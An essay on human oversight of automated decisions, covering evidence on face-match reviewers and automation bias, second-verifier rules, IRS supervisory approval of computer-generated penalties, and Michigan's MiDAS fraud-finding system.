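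Telling these situations apart requires knowing the right answers. Langer and colleagues point out that some aims have no agreed answer, because definitions of fairness conflict and no system can satisfy all of them. Face matching is much easier to test. A police force can search its database for people it knows are not in it, collect the lookalikes the software returns, and mix them with true matches for its officers to check.

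Such a test needs more cases than one might expect. Suppose officers miss 20 of 100 false matches. With 95% confidence, their true miss rate lies between about 13% and 29%. The force can measure what a second checker adds only on those 20 misses. If she catches 6 of them, her true success rate on such cases could be anywhere from about 15% to 52%, a range too wide to show whether she is worth her salary. With 1,000 false matches and the same proportions, the range narrows to between 24% and 37%. At three minutes per comparison, having two people check each of those 1,000 pairs takes 100 hours. The border service imagined earlier would spend five times as long on second checks in a single day.

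Officers may concentrate harder when they know someone is testing them. Airport security avoids this problem with software that inserts pictures of fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments, then shows the screener whether she caught them. The EDPS recommends this mainly to keep people alert, but a police force could also use planted false matches to measure its officers' miss rate during ordinary work, provided it withdraws any match they accept before it leads to an arrest.

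### Whether the authority must prove it first

Controlling the institution and requiring a second verifier are compatible. An authority can prove that its software works, test its officers, obtain public approval and still require two people to check each match. Green's proposal allows any form of human review that the evidence supports. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) bases oversight on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives. According to the EDPS's summary, Laux's six principles include collective decision-making, which can reduce individual bias without guaranteeing competence, and a duty to justify deployment. The EDPS itself wants institutional review, such as public evaluation and approval before deployment, to complement human oversight.

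The disagreement is about what an authority may do while it has no evidence that human review works. Green would presume that it does not, and would keep the tool out of use until the agency proves otherwise. In 2022 he found no policy that required agencies to test how people and algorithms perform together before deployment. Article 14 of the AI Act also does not expressly require a police force to test its own officers before the first search.

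An authority that wants to deploy before testing can argue that test results may not hold in a busy station or after a software update, and Langer and colleagues do not settle how often it should repeat its tests. Delay also does harm if the tool could have found a missing child. But when an authority deploys an untested check, the people whom the software wrongly identifies bear the risk while the authority learns whether the check works.

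This argument for deploying first is weak for face matches, because a police force can test its officers on old photographs without arresting anyone. A legislature could ask for the results before it decides that requiring a second verifier is disproportionate.

The demand for proof is much harder to meet when nobody can establish the right answer, as when an official judges whether an asylum applicant's story is plausible. In such cases it could amount to a ban on the tool. Green would accept that result, because in his scheme people decide alone until research shows that a tool helps them. Gaube and colleagues leave open what should happen where meaningful oversight is impossible.

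## Whether a second checker catches the first one's errors

Psychologists have often measured how well one person compares faces, sometimes testing staff who do it for a living. There is less evidence on how often a second checker repeats the first one's mistakes, but this seems to depend on whether the two work together or separately.

### How often one reviewer errs

Facial recognition software often returns a candidate list, the faces in a database that most resemble the one in the search, and a person then decides whether any of them is a match. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested how well people do this, using real passport photographs and the software that the Australian Passport Office used to look for people applying under a second name. Each list held eight faces from a database of more than a million. In half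 of the lists, the researchers had replaced the weakest candidate with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had to pick out the applicant or say that none of the faces matched.

The 24 passport officers who checked such lists as part of their daily work were right 48.1% of the time. A comparison group of 48 students and members of the public scored 47.6%. The officers' accuracy did not depend on length of service, but their individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%. Seven specialist examiners, who compare faces in detail when colleagues suspect fraud, got 69.1% right. They picked a wrong face, the error that matters most to an innocent person, less often than the other groups did, but overlooked the applicant about as often.

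A list of eight allows nine possible answers, so these scores are much better than guessing. They are still low, partly because software searching a million faces finds closer lookalikes than a researcher could find by hand, which leaves the reviewer with the hardest cases. The photographs were also taken years apart. In an earlier round with students, accuracy was 45.1% for photographs of adults in their forties and 39.0% for photographs of children. The children's faces had changed more in six years than the adults' had in ten.

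Checking one face against one photograph is easier, but officers still make mistakes. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them and accepted 14% of the fraudulent photographs. The burglary example's assumed rate of one miss in five is therefore not especially pessimistic.

Whether an error is caught depends a lot on who does the checking. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports scores on the candidate-list test of 76% for seven super-recognisers, people with a natural gift for faces, 69% for forensic examiners and 46% for students. Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, found a similar order on another difficult test. Examiners, super-recognisers and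 facial reviewers all beat students and fingerprint examiners, though individuals varied widely. UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018) describes facial reviewers as specialists who make quicker decisions, for example on visa applications. Two verifiers who satisfy Article 14(5) could therefore be very good at the task or little better than an ordinary member of the public.

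### What the machine's answer does to the reviewer

An officer who receives a name from a search sees the software's verdict, but participants in the candidate-list test did not. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) measured the effect of such a verdict in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. They showed 129 people in the United States 78 pairs of faces, each for two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave their own answer, then saw a simulated recognition system's answer and could change theirs. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

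The system's advice raised participants' accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%. They would have been more accurate still if they had always followed it, because they overruled many of its correct answers.

But a verifier's job is to catch the few answers that are wrong, so average accuracy is not quite the right measure for a safeguard. The system made six errors, and participants saw a wrong answer 774 times in total. On 138 of those occasions, a participant who had been right switched to the system's answer. This happened on a third of the occasions when people had called their first answer a guess, and on about 7% of those when they had been certain.

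The experiment may overstate the problem, because people could no longer see the faces when the system gave its answer. An officer with both photographs on her desk can look again. Time pressure made people change their answers more often, but it did not clearly make them accept more of the system's errors. With only two errors at each speed, the experiment could easily have missed such an effect. An earlier version with an easier test showed the same general pattern, but the result was not statistically significant.

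People can follow a machine even when they underestimate its reliability. *Automation*, a report for NASA by Skitka, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their other instruments were always right. On average, they estimated that the aid was about 82% reliable, when the true figure was 94%. Yet when the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, they followed it in an average of 3.92 of six cases, making what psychologists call commission errors. Only one student never did so.

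The aid also gave no alert during six events that needed a response. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events (omission errors), compared with 0.18 for students who had to watch the instruments without it. The aid was still useful overall, since students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for the others.

Accepting a false match is a commission error. Overlooking a wanted man because the software did not flag him is an omission error, which the two-person rule does nothing to prevent.

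### Two people at one screen

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews failed to respond to events that the automation had missed (omission errors) as often as solo performers did, and they followed wrong directives (commission errors) as often. Training that focused on automation bias reduced commission errors in this experiment but not omission errors.

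This is the most awkward result in the literature on automation bias for anyone who expects a second checker to help. *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias*, an article on software for personnel selection, concludes from it that team decisions are not a suitable remedy. But the crews decided jointly, and nobody recorded one member's verdict before the other could influence it. The result therefore counts heavily against having a sergeant look over an officer's shoulder and agree with her, but less against sending the photographs to a colleague in another building who answers alone. The task was also flying, not checking photographs, and an experiment that finds no difference cannot rule out a small one.

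Pairs do somewhat better with faces. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) summarises work by Dowsett and Burton in which people matched faces in pairs. This helped, but a pair was at most as accurate as its better member, or less accurate than it would have been if the two people's errors were independent. If a pair can only equal its better member, an office that had tested its staff could get the same result from that person alone.

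### Two people who never meet

The most encouraging results come from teams whose members have no contact. Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues (2018), in *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, gave 114 students a version of the passport task with four candidates per list. The students rated each candidate on a five-point scale from certain non-match to certain match. The researchers then drew random teams from the 95 students who had rated the same images and averaged each team's ratings, repeating this 1,000 times for each team size.

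Accuracy was measured by the area under the curve, the chance that a true match gets a higher rating than a non-match, with ties counting half. Individuals averaged 0.873, which means they ranked the two in the wrong order about 13% of the time. Teams of three averaged 0.941, an error rate of about 6%. Teams of three drawn from students who had done well on earlier face tests reached 0.963. Adding members beyond about eight barely improved the score.

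Choosing better people helped less than combining the answers of ordinary ones. Students who had scored well above average on the earlier tests got 77.9% of the lists right a week later, compared with 70.5% for the whole group. An authority can do both, and the two gains add up.

Article 14(5) requires confirmation from two people, not an average of their ratings, so either can veto a match. In Balsdon and colleagues' data, individual students declared a match in 20.8% of the lists without one, counting "unsure" as a match, and found the applicant in 74.5% of the lists with one. If two such students both had to confirm a match, and their errors were independent, these rates would fall to 4.3% and 55.5%. The second veto would remove four fifths of the false matches, but the share of true matches lost would rise from about a quarter to almost half.

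Averaging avoids some of this loss because it takes into account how sure each person was. One checker's "certain match" can outweigh another's hesitation, whereas under a veto a hesitant "no" is enough to reject the match. Where the two-person rule applies, a third checker can still settle such cases.

Balsdon and colleagues also looked for the expected benefit of variety among checkers. Some teams consistently did better than their members' individual accuracy predicted, but this advantage disappeared on a measure that ignores a person's general tendency to say "yes" or "no". The researchers suspect that a good team simply balances someone who says "match" too readily with someone who says it too rarely. Mixing verifiers with different training may still be sensible, but this experiment gives no support for it.

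A machine can also be one of the independent judges. According to Hua and colleagues, researchers have statistically combined separate decisions by people and algorithms and obtained better results than either achieved alone. Howard and colleagues, citing Phillips and colleagues, describe how a forensic laboratory could do this. The examiner would decide without seeing the algorithm's result, and a third party would combine the two. This is harder in a police database search because the software has already chosen the faces the officer sees.

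### What makes a second check independent

Howard and colleagues measured how knowing an earlier verdict affects a checker. They gave volunteers in Maryland a paper booklet with 12 difficult pairs of faces and analysed 343 sets of answers. One group simply compared the faces. For the other groups, each pair carried a label, "same person" or "different people", which the researchers attributed to either a computer or a human. Half of the volunteers in each of these groups saw a given pair with one label and half saw it with the other, so the labels were wrong as often as right.

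| Label beside the faces | Pairs of different people judged "same" | Pairs of the same person judged "same" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |

Volunteers expressed more distrust of other people's identifications than of a computer's, but identifications attributed to a person swayed them as much as those attributed to a computer. An authority that hides the software's score from the second verifier but shows her a colleague's signature has therefore removed only one of two influences on her judgment.

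The effect is limited. Volunteers still rejected three quarters of the false matches labelled "same person", so a second checker who knows the first verdict can still catch many errors. The difference between labelled and unlabelled pairs is also less certain than the difference between the two labels, because the margins of error touch. However, these labels were no more accurate than chance, and an officer whose colleagues are usually right has more reason to accept their verdicts.

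The labels changed how much resemblance volunteers required before saying "same". For middling judgements, the change was a full step on a seven-point scale, for instance from "not sure" to "somewhat certain". Volunteers could tell the two kinds of pair apart about equally well with and without the labels, so the labels did not make them look less carefully, and urging the second verifier to concentrate would not address the problem. Instructions to disregard the machine don't work well either. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, also put labels beside pairs of faces, and according to Hua and colleagues, participants followed the labels even when told to ignore them.

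The safest course is to give the second verifier the two photographs without the score, the candidate's rank, the first answer or the story of the case, and to store her answer before the system reveals anything else. The rules also have to restrict later changes to that answer. Hua and colleagues' participants all committed to an answer before they saw the system's verdict, and some still gave up correct answers when they were allowed to revise them. If an officer wants to change a rejection into a confirmation after seeing the score, the case should go to someone else.

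If the second checker receives only matches that the first has confirmed, she knows his answer before she reviews a case. The parallel review that the EDPS describes avoids this because both people see every case. Mixing some of the first checker's rejections into the second checker's queue would take less work.

Independence also depends on whom the verifier has to please. These face-matching experiments did not test this, since their volunteers didn't work for the person whose answer they were checking. The nearest evidence is indirect and comes from flight simulations, cited in *Check the box!*, in which responsibility for overall performance or for accurate decisions reduced automation bias. A second verifier who reports to the head of the investigation may feel responsible for the arrest, while one who reports to a separate identification unit can be responsible for getting the match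 right. This supports separating the reporting lines, though less strongly than a direct test could.

Finally, the authority needs to know whether the arrangement works, and it cannot learn this from ordinary cases. White and colleagues cite an estimate that one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. The staff they tested checked about 60 candidate lists a day, so a reviewer would meet a fraudulent application about once every seven working days and need about three years to meet a hundred. She would also never learn which ones she had missed. The researchers therefore suggest inserting known matches into the lists. One a day would produce a hundred test cases in about five months. Under the two-person rule, both verifiers should separately receive the same planted false matches, so that the authority can count how many both accept.

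The share of false matches that both checkers miss will probably exceed the product of their individual miss rates, even if they never speak to each other. Some strangers look so alike that nearly everyone mistakes them for the same person. If the chance of a miss varies from one false match to the next, the share that two isolated checkers of equal ability both miss is, on average, the square of the mean chance plus its variance. Suppose the chance of a miss is 5% for four fifths of false matches and 80% for the rest. Each checker misses 20% on average, but both miss 13%, not 4%. This variance increases shared misses just as copying between checkers does, and hiding the first checker's answer from the second does not reduce it.

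The software's errors may well include many such pairs. Howard and colleagues note that people and algorithms may be misled by the same features of a face, in which case some of the algorithm's mistakes will be hard for anyone to see. A third or fourth ordinary checker would do little to catch those mistakes. A sharper image, a trained examiner, or evidence unrelated to faces, such as where the man was that night, might help.

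### From the laboratory to an office with a quota

Conditions in a busy office are mostly worse than in these experiments. Laboratory tests usually make half of the pairs true matches and half false. Good software produces a smaller share of false matches, and people tend to overlook what they rarely see. White and colleagues cite a simulated identity check in which people got worse at detecting mismatches when only one pair in ten was a mismatch. Inserted test cases make errors more common, so the measured miss rate may be lower than the reviewers' ordinary one.

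Reviewers also tire. Fysh and Bindemann cite earlier studies showing that accuracy on mismatched faces falls considerably over one long session, and also under time pressure. Poor images add to the difficulty. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that people rely more on the algorithm when masks hide part of the face, as they may in images of burglars.

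In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment on prescribing software, neither interruptions nor more complex cases significantly changed how often participants followed wrong advice or overlooked problems that the software had missed. The pressure of a quota may therefore make people worse at the task without making them defer more to the machine.

Officers have some advantages over the students. An officer can ask for a better photograph or spend an hour on a comparison, and she knows that someone may go to jail if she is wrong. Results from students probably carry over to staff like the ordinary passport staff, who scored the same as untrained people, but the specialist examiners did much better.

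None of these experiments tested the two-person rule. Skitka and colleagues studied crews who decided together, Balsdon and colleagues simulated their teams by computer after the participants had finished, and the earlier human reviewer in Howard and colleagues' booklet was fictitious. A direct test would let the officer who ran the search act as first verifier, as recital 73 allows, then send the same images to a second person and require both to confirm the match. It would count how many false and true matches this procedure rejects. It should also compare second verifiers who know the first answer with those who don't.

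The results are hardest to apply to officials who check text, such as a language model's summary of an interview. Someone verifying a face match has both photographs, but someone reading a summary cannot see what it leaves out unless she also reads the interview. The closest parallel is the event that the flight aid failed to announce, and Skitka and colleagues found no benefit from either training or a second crew member for that kind of error. Monitoring cockpit gauges is very different from checking interview summaries, but if the parallel holds, two officials who read the same summary would tend to miss the same omission, and it would be better for one of them to start with the transcript.

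## Supervisor sign-off and automatic assessment in tax

In 1998, the US Congress required officials of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, to get a supervisor's written approval for many penalties. It exempted penalties that a computer calculates by itself, so these can be valid even if no official has seen them.

Section 6751(b) of the Internal Revenue Code, reproduced in Tax Notes' *Sec. 6751 Procedural requirements*, bars the IRS from assessing a penalty unless "the immediate supervisor of the individual making such determination", or a designated higher official, has personally approved it in writing. Assessing a penalty means formally recording it as a debt, which the agency can then collect. The section makes two exceptions. The first lists particular penalties, mainly for filing or paying late. The second covers "any other penalty automatically calculated through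 electronic means", without naming any penalty or limiting what a computer may calculate.

This is dual sign-off. The supervisor must approve the penalty, but the section does not require her to open the taxpayer's file.

### Why Congress wanted a second signature

Congress was more worried about IRS agents using penalties as threats than about agents making mistakes. The Senate Finance Committee wrote in 1998 that penalties should not serve as a "bargaining chip", and a tax lawyer from the American Bar Association testified that the IRS often threatened penalties when a taxpayer would not settle. Requiring a supervisor's signature makes it harder for an agent to threaten a penalty as a bluff.

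In 2016, the Tax Court, where taxpayers can contest a bill before paying it, left the rule with little force. In *Graev*, nine judges held, with five dissenting, that the IRS could obtain the approval at any time before assessment. Assessment comes after any court case, so a taxpayer who objected during the case that nobody had approved his penalty was too early.

In *Chai* (2017), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed with the *Graev* dissenters. It reasoned that a supervisor's approval adds nothing after a court has upheld the penalty, because she can no longer refuse. It also reasoned that court review doesn't protect taxpayers who settle under threat, since their cases never reach the court. It therefore held that the IRS must get the approval by the day it issues the notice of deficiency, the letter that states the extra tax and opens the way to the Tax Court. The IRS must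 also prove the approval as part of its case for the penalty. The Tax Court partly overruled its *Graev* decision later that year.

The IRS had tried to use the electronic exemption in *Chai* as well. The taxpayer, an architect, had not reported $2 million he received for his part in a tax shelter business, and the IRS called his penalty a mechanical computation. But the notice carried a manager's name, and an attached form gave an employee's reasons for thinking the taxpayer had no good excuse. The court held that a penalty based on an employee's judgement was not automatic.

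### When the supervisor signs, and what the signature proves

The Tax Court then went further than *Chai* and required approval before the IRS formally told the taxpayer about the penalty. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition* (2026) describes how this rule applied in one case, *Battat*. On 28 November 2011, an agent wrote to a couple proposing a 20% penalty and inviting them to consent to it. Her acting supervisor approved it ten days later, more than four months before the notice of deficiency. In 2021, the Tax Court ruled that he had signed too late.

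The ruling did not last. The Eleventh Circuit, another appeals court, held in a separate case that the law sets no deadline tied to the first letter, and the Tax Court had to restore the couple's penalty of $345,000 (Lucero, *Justices Won't Hear Couple's IRS Penalty Approval Fight*, 2026). The Supreme Court declined to hear the couple's appeal in April 2026, a week after it turned away a similar one from a Texas physician (Bloomberg Law, *Supreme Court Passes on Case Challenging IRS Penalty Approval*, 2026). The taxpayers' *Reply Brief* (2026) in the physician's case pointed out that the IRS had for years told agents in its own manual to get approval before offering anyone a chance to agree to a penalty.

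If the aim is to stop agents from bluffing, the Tax Court's deadline makes more sense, because a taxpayer who receives such a letter may agree to pay before any supervisor has looked at the case. The IRS replies that no court has found an agent using a penalty as a bargaining chip. That is weak evidence because, as the Second Circuit explained, a threat that works produces a settlement and no judgment. The government's better argument is that an agent who knows her supervisor will have to sign is less likely to propose a bad penalty.

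The law is lenient about how much the supervisor has to do. Under the IRS's *Rules for Supervisory Approval of Penalties* (2024), which apply to penalties assessed since 23 December 2024, any writing that shows assent is enough, even without a signature. Commenters had asked for digital signatures with time stamps, but the IRS refused, arguing that such formalities would let people escape penalties they deserved.

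The regulations define the immediate supervisor as someone with responsibility to "review" a proposed penalty, which the IRS takes to mean judging whether it is appropriate. But they require no record of that judgement. In one of their examples, a supervisor signs a cover memo that sends the case to the appeals office, and this counts as approval. In another, a supervisor notices that an agent has overlooked a penalty and emails her to add it "if the math checks out". The agent reviews the facts and adds it. The regulations treat the penalty as her proposal, so the supervisor seems free to approve a penalty he suggested himself.

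Courts don't examine the review behind a supervisor's signature. The IRS cites one decision that accepted a stamp and another in which the Tax Court called questioning the agent and her supervisor "immaterial and wholly irrelevant", because the file already contained a written approval. The litigation since *Graev* has therefore produced very little evidence on whether supervisors catch errors, though it has produced a lot of law on when they must sign. When some commenters told the IRS that the approval process was ineffective, it replied that this was outside the scope of the regulations.

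The supervisor may catch few of the agent's mistakes, because she always knows the agent's answer before giving hers. In the face-matching experiment by Howard and colleagues, an earlier verdict swayed people even when it was no better than chance. An audit could test this by giving reviewers from another office a sample of approved penalties with the agent's conclusion removed.

### A penalty that nobody reviewed

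The Tax Court first ruled on fully automatic accuracy penalties in *Walquist v. Commissioner*, whose text appears in Tax Notes' *Tax Court Upholds Deficiencies, Imposes Frivolous Argument Penalty* (2019). The Walquists, a married couple from Minnesota, had reported income of $94,114 for 2014 and subtracted $87,648 on a theory about "lawful money". They had also left out $1,215 in unemployment benefits that the state had reported to the IRS, and a computer detected the mismatch.

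On 26 July 2017, the program sent the couple a letter proposing $13,832 in extra tax and a 20% penalty of $2,766.40. The penalty was for a substantial understatement, which is a shortfall of more than $5,000 or 10% of the correct tax, whichever is greater. The letter gave them 30 days to reply, and they didn't. No human examiner had reviewed the penalty when the program issued a notice of deficiency with the same figures on 30 August.

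The court held that the exemption applied because the computer had used a formula to determine both whether a penalty was due and its amount, as it does for late filing, a penalty that Congress exempted by name. The court also reasoned that a program does not bargain for settlements. A post on the tax law blog Procedurally Taxing, *some facts about the walquist case along with some nuance*, quotes the court's further reasoning that no "individual" had made the determination, so there was nobody whose supervisor could approve it.

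This is a sensible reading of the words, but the couple never seriously contested it. They represented themselves, demanded that the court garnish the Treasury Secretary's wages and did not appear for trial. The court fined them $12,500 for frivolous arguments. Taxpayers with better arguments now face the precedent set in this case.

After the couple went to court, the IRS's counsel, the first lawyer to review the computer's figures, reduced the tax to $12,220 and the penalty to $2,444. As the post notes, the couple saved $1,934 plus interest by paying a $60 filing fee. A supervisor who approved only the penalty might have missed the excess, but finding it required someone to open the file.

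Since *Walquist*, which concerned a penalty that depends on arithmetic, the Tax Court has applied the exemption to a penalty that depends on intent. Parker Tax Publishing's *No Supervisory Approval Needed for Assessment of Penalties Under Sec. 6721(e)* (2023) reports on *Piper Trucking*, in which a computer program had assessed a penalty for intentionally disregarding the duty to file wage statements. A computer can easily calculate the amount of such a penalty, but the reasoning about formulas in *Walquist* doesn't cover whether the employer acted intentionally.

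### How a person's involvement triggers the second signature

Under the 2024 regulations, a penalty counts as automatic, and is exempt from supervisor approval, if an IRS program generates the notice that proposes it. It stops being automatic if the taxpayer challenges the penalty or the underlying tax and an employee considers the challenge before the IRS sends the notice of deficiency, or before assessment for penalties that need no such notice. The employee's supervisor must then approve the penalty.

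Both conditions have to hold. In one example in the regulations, a taxpayer answers the computer's letter only to ask for more time. The IRS grants the extension, he sends nothing else, and the program issues the notice of deficiency. The penalty still counts as automatic because he never challenged it.

| What happens before the notice of deficiency | Who considers the penalty | Must a supervisor approve it? |
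|---|---|---|
| A computer proposes it and the taxpayer does not reply | Nobody | No |
| A computer proposes it and the taxpayer asks only for more time | Nobody | No |
| A computer proposes it, the taxpayer challenges it, and no employee considers the challenge | Nobody | No |
| A computer proposes it, the taxpayer challenges it, and an employee considers the challenge | The employee and a supervisor | Yes |
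| An employee proposes it after an audit | The employee and a supervisor | Yes |

Two officials examine a penalty if the taxpayer objects, but none do if the taxpayer stays silent. No route in the table leads to a check by exactly one person. If the second signature is meant to catch mistakes, this arrangement is backwards, because it gives another examination only to penalties that a human has already examined.

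It also gives the agency an incentive to leave taxpayers' letters unopened, because an office that reads one must then obtain an approval and prove it in court, and may lose the penalty if the form is missing. One commenter raised this danger and asked that any challenge end the exemption, whether or not an employee considered it. The IRS answered that its policy of giving taxpayers full and fair consideration should prevent such conduct. It added that even if an employee did ignore a letter, there would be no bargaining and no individual whose supervisor could sign.

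That answer is consistent as long as the rule exists only to prevent bargaining. But in *Battat* the Department of Justice defended late approvals partly by saying that a supervisor's check also guards against "the imposition of erroneous penalties". A computer with the wrong facts also imposes erroneous penalties. The government has relied on the narrow purpose to justify omitting a supervisor's approval, but on the broader one to justify accepting it late.

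The National Taxpayers Union (NTU), a campaign group, objected to the draft regulations because under the exemption the taxpayer can be the first human to see a penalty. The exemption in effect makes taxpayers the first checkers. They know their own affairs better than any official, which helps, but they have to receive the letter, understand it and answer in time. *Walquist Harms the Poor* (2021), an article in the *Minnesota Law Review*, argues that the burden of the ruling falls on poorer taxpayers. That seems likely, if only because people who move often and cannot afford an adviser are more likely to miss a deadline.

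Suppose a program wrongly penalises 100 people and 60 of them write back. Two officials review each of those 60 cases, while the other 40 people pay without anyone reviewing theirs. The IRS would learn more about its program if supervisors used some of their time to check a sample of the unanswered notices.

### Negligence by computer

The dispute is sharpest over the negligence penalty, which is also 20% of the underpaid tax. Negligence here includes failing to make a reasonable attempt to comply with tax law. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS that helps taxpayers, argues in its recommendation to Congress, *Require an Employee to Determine and a Supervisor to Approve All Negligence* (2024), that no computer can judge negligence because it depends on what the person knew, did and intended.

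IRS computers propose the penalty anyway. One program compares tax returns with information from employers, banks and others. If it finds that a taxpayer has left out reported income for the second year in a row, it adds the negligence penalty. The IRS's lawyers advised in 2007 that this was appropriate when no other evidence suggested that the omission was not negligent. But the Service points out that the program doesn't look for other evidence. The bank may have made a mistake, or posted its form to an old address, so that the taxpayer never knew about the income. An official could sometimes discover this from the file, even if the taxpayer never replied.

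The Service does not object to automation in general. It accepts automatic penalties for filing or paying late, which make up most of the total. In the 2023 fiscal year, individuals, estates and trusts received 38.2 million income tax penalties. Failure to pay accounted for 18.6 million, failure to pay estimated tax for 14.2 million, late filing for 3.3 million and bad checks for 1.5 million. All other kinds accounted for roughly 600,000, including those that officials had already reviewed.

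These figures weaken the argument from volume. Supervisors could not reasonably sign 38 million forms, but a ten-minute review of each of the remaining 600,000 penalties would take the IRS 100,000 hours a year, or about 50 full-time staff. Negligence penalties from the matching program can only be part of that number, so reviewing them would take less time. A reviewer could compare two addresses in ten minutes, though that may be too little time to judge someone's state of mind.

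The Service wants Congress to take the negligence penalty out of the electronic exemption, so that an employee would have to decide on the penalty and a supervisor would have to approve it. The Treasury has instead proposed, in its budget plans, to exempt all accuracy penalties, including negligence, from supervisory approval. The Treasury's proposal would end the oddity in the table, but it would do so by removing the supervisor from the cases that still require one.

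The bill that has made the most progress would not change the exemption. The House of Representatives' *Fair and Accountable IRS Reviews Act* (2025), passed on 1 December 2025, would require approval before the IRS sends the taxpayer any written communication about a penalty, and would define the immediate supervisor as the person the employee reports to. Its sponsor, Glenn Grothman, argued that the 2024 regulations had improperly widened the range of officials who could approve penalties, according to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Fines’ Supervisory Review Blessed by Bipartisan House Vote* (2025). The latest step listed in wtfvote.us' *Fair and Accountable IRS Reviews Act* is the bill's referral to the Senate Finance Committee on 2 December.

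The bill would fit awkwardly with the current regulations. Under those regulations, an automatic penalty needs supervisor approval once an employee considers a taxpayer's challenge to it. By then the taxpayer has already received a computer-generated letter, so the bill's deadline for approval would seem to have passed before any official was involved. Read literally, the bill could let a taxpayer defeat an automatic penalty just by getting an IRS employee to read his objection. The IRS could avoid this by treating the employee's decision as a new determination with its own deadline, or by arguing that a penalty which starts out automatic stays automatic. The second approach would end supervisor approval in cases where a taxpayer's objection now triggers it.

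## Benefit decisions after human checks were removed or became nominal

An IRS computer can propose a negligence penalty when someone leaves reported income off their tax return two years in a row. From October 2013 to August 2015, a computer at Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency went further and decided that people had committed fraud, which depends on intent. Australia's welfare agency began raising debts in a similar way in 2015. In the Netherlands, officials reviewed the childcare benefit files that a computer had selected, but tens of thousands of parents were wrongly told to repay money.

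### Michigan: fraud by default

The agency's system was called MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System. According to a 2020 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a lawsuit by benefit claimants, MiDAS compared the wages employers had paid with the benefits people had claimed. When it detected a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, with ten days to answer online or fourteen on paper. A claimant who did not answer in time was found to have committed intentional fraud. MiDAS had no means of determining intent, and some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding even when the claimant indicated that she had not meant to give false information.

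The agency then demanded the overpaid benefits back, plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. If the claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, it took her tax refunds and, if those did not cover the debt, part of her wages. Several plaintiffs said they had moved or stopped checking their online accounts, and had learned of the finding long afterwards.

Some of the discrepancies were not real. In another ruling in the same case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes a formula known as income spreading. If an employer reported only a total for the quarter, MiDAS divided it equally across the quarter's 13 weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in five weeks, lost her job and claimed benefits for the next eight would appear to have earned $500 in each week on benefits. One plaintiff pointed to a notice stating that she had earned exactly $733.45 in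 every week for three months. The agency wanted $4,706 back from her, plus a penalty of $18,824.

Employees could carry out most of the steps themselves, and the file showed either an employee's name or the word "batch", which meant the computer. This distinction had limited effect, because employees and the computer followed the same agency decision rules, called "logic trees", and both treated an unanswered questionnaire as fraud. One plaintiff's files carried the name of the employee who had opened them, but the computer had moved them from pending to closed within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. The agency's witness still maintained that an examiner had made the decisions.

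FAST Enterprises, which built the system, and CSG Government Solutions, a consultancy that helped manage the project, tried to get the lawsuit dismissed. They argued that human examiners had decided most of the plaintiffs' cases, so automation had not injured them. The judge replied that the plaintiffs could have lost their property without a fair procedure even if employees had taken part at every step. The companies' argument relied on the kind of weak human check that Green warned can make a bad tool look acceptable.

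CSG had proposed a less automatic design, in which MiDAS would recommend a decision and an examiner would make it. The examiner could accept a recommendation alone but would need a manager's approval to reject it, even when the recommendation was a finding of fraud.

### How often the fraud findings were wrong

The best-known figure is that 93% of the cases the state reviewed turned out not to be fraud, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that December. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017), a union newspaper article, gives the counts as 20,965 of 22,427 cases. That early review covered fewer than half of the 53,633 cases that MiDAS had flagged, but later accounts, including an explainer by the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), give 93% as the system's error rate.

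The final review allows a better comparison. It covered 62,784 cases in which the claimant had not appealed, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 in cases that the computer had started and an investigator had taken up. It reversed 43,928 findings in total, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). The 93% figure comes from a different review, so it is not directly comparable with the 44%.

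The lower rate may be partly due to the investigators, but the review cannot show how much, because the computer did not refer cases to them at random. An earlier notice, *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), says that the cases with staff involvement also included contact with the claimant. People who never received the questionnaire were probably more common among the computer-only cases, and a finding based on a missing reply is easy to overturn. The division between the groups is also uncertain, because in May 2017 the agency counted about 28,000 cases with some staff involvement, over 5,000 more than it counted in August as referred to an investigator.

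In most of the reversed cases, the agency said, people had received benefits to which they were not entitled but had not intended fraud, so a reversal did not mean that the claimant owed nothing. If anything, this makes the investigators' record look worse, because MiDAS could not judge intent and that work was left to them. Even if the investigators deserve credit for the whole difference between the groups, they failed to catch roughly 9,900 unsound fraud findings.

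### Australia: a year's income spread over every fortnight

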